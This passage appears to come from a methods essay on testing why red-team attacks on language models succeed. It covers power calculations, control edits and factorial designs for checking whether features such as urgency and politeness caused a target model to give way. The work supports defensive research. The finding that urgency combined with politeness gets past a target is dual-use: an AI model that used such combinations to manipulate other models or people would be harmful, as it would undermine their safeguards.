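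A small experiment is especially misleading when it finds no effect. Melcer and colleagues calculated that 30 trials per condition gave them a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, compared with only 12% for five trials. If the code-word team finds no effect from removing urgency, it should report how large an effect its data could have missed. Testing four strategies, with the usual correction for four tests, would also raise the number of prompts needed per group from 385 to about 550.

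### What the results would mean

The table covers the main patterns. "Falls" and "rises" refer to changes larger than those in the control copies, where the editor removed or added something the rationale does not mention.

| Prompts after the rationale swap | Success after removing the named feature | Success after adding it to failed prompts | Why the attacker wrote the prompt | Why the target gave way |
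|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change as predicted | Falls | Rises | The rationale explains the named feature | The feature is a cause, and not only in the prompts that succeeded |
| Change as predicted | Falls | No change | The rationale explains the named feature | The feature matters, but probably needs something else in the successful prompts |
| Change as predicted | No change | Rises | The rationale explains the named feature | The feature can work, but these prompts had enough without it |
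| Change as predicted | No change | No change | The rationale explains the named feature | The rationale is probably wrong |
| Do not change | Falls | Rises | The attacker would have used the feature anyway | The rationale names a real cause |
| Do not change | No change | No change | The rationale explains little | The rationale is probably wrong |

In the fifth row, a developer could still use the rationale, as long as it predicts more than the outsider's explanation does.

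### Edits that change more than one thing

The control edit accounts for changes in length and coherence, but removing a deadline may also make a message calmer, and calmness is hard to separate from a lack of urgency. Adding a third copy, with the deadline reworded but not removed, would help. If rewording the deadline lowers the success rate as much as removing it does, the target was probably responding to the wording. Blind coders can also rate all the copies for tone and fluency to show what else the edits changed.

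The team should set a rule in advance for excluding messages whose whole story depends on the deadline. It should also report how many it excluded, since the result won't apply to such messages.

Mayne and colleagues also warn that changing one feature at a time can miss how features interact, and that random insertions can produce text nobody would write. They avoided both problems by comparing similar cases already in their data. A red team could likewise match prompts from its own records that differ in urgency and little else. Matched prompts read naturally but may differ in ways nobody noticed, so they are useful for checking the results from the edited copies but don't replace them.

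### Strategies that work only in combination

Suppose urgency works only in a polite message:

| | Polite | Not polite |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 60% | 42% |
| Not urgent | 40% | 40% |

Removing urgency from the full message lowers the success rate by 20 points, and removing politeness lowers it by 18. Each seems to account for nearly the whole gain because each has little effect without the other. This can also make the control misleading. If the editor chooses politeness as the unnamed feature, the two edited copies succeed 40% and 42% of the time, and the team could conclude that urgency matters no more than any other detail. Using several randomly chosen control edits makes this mistake less likely.

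The remedy is to test all four versions and calculate the interaction, which is the effect of urgency in polite messages minus its effect in the others:

(60 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 18 points

Detecting an interaction of this size with separate groups would take about 235 prompts for each version, or 940 in total. Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay study and Nisbett and Bellows's job application study both used this kind of design. Each added feature doubles the number of versions, so a team can test only a few features together and should begin with those named in the rationale.

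Combinations don't always matter much. In the petition experiment, a strategy that could draw on all the others raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. When a combination does matter, an attacker that credits urgency alone has given an incomplete explanation. The attack did need urgency, but a developer who tested the target with blunt, urgent messages would find almost no weakness.
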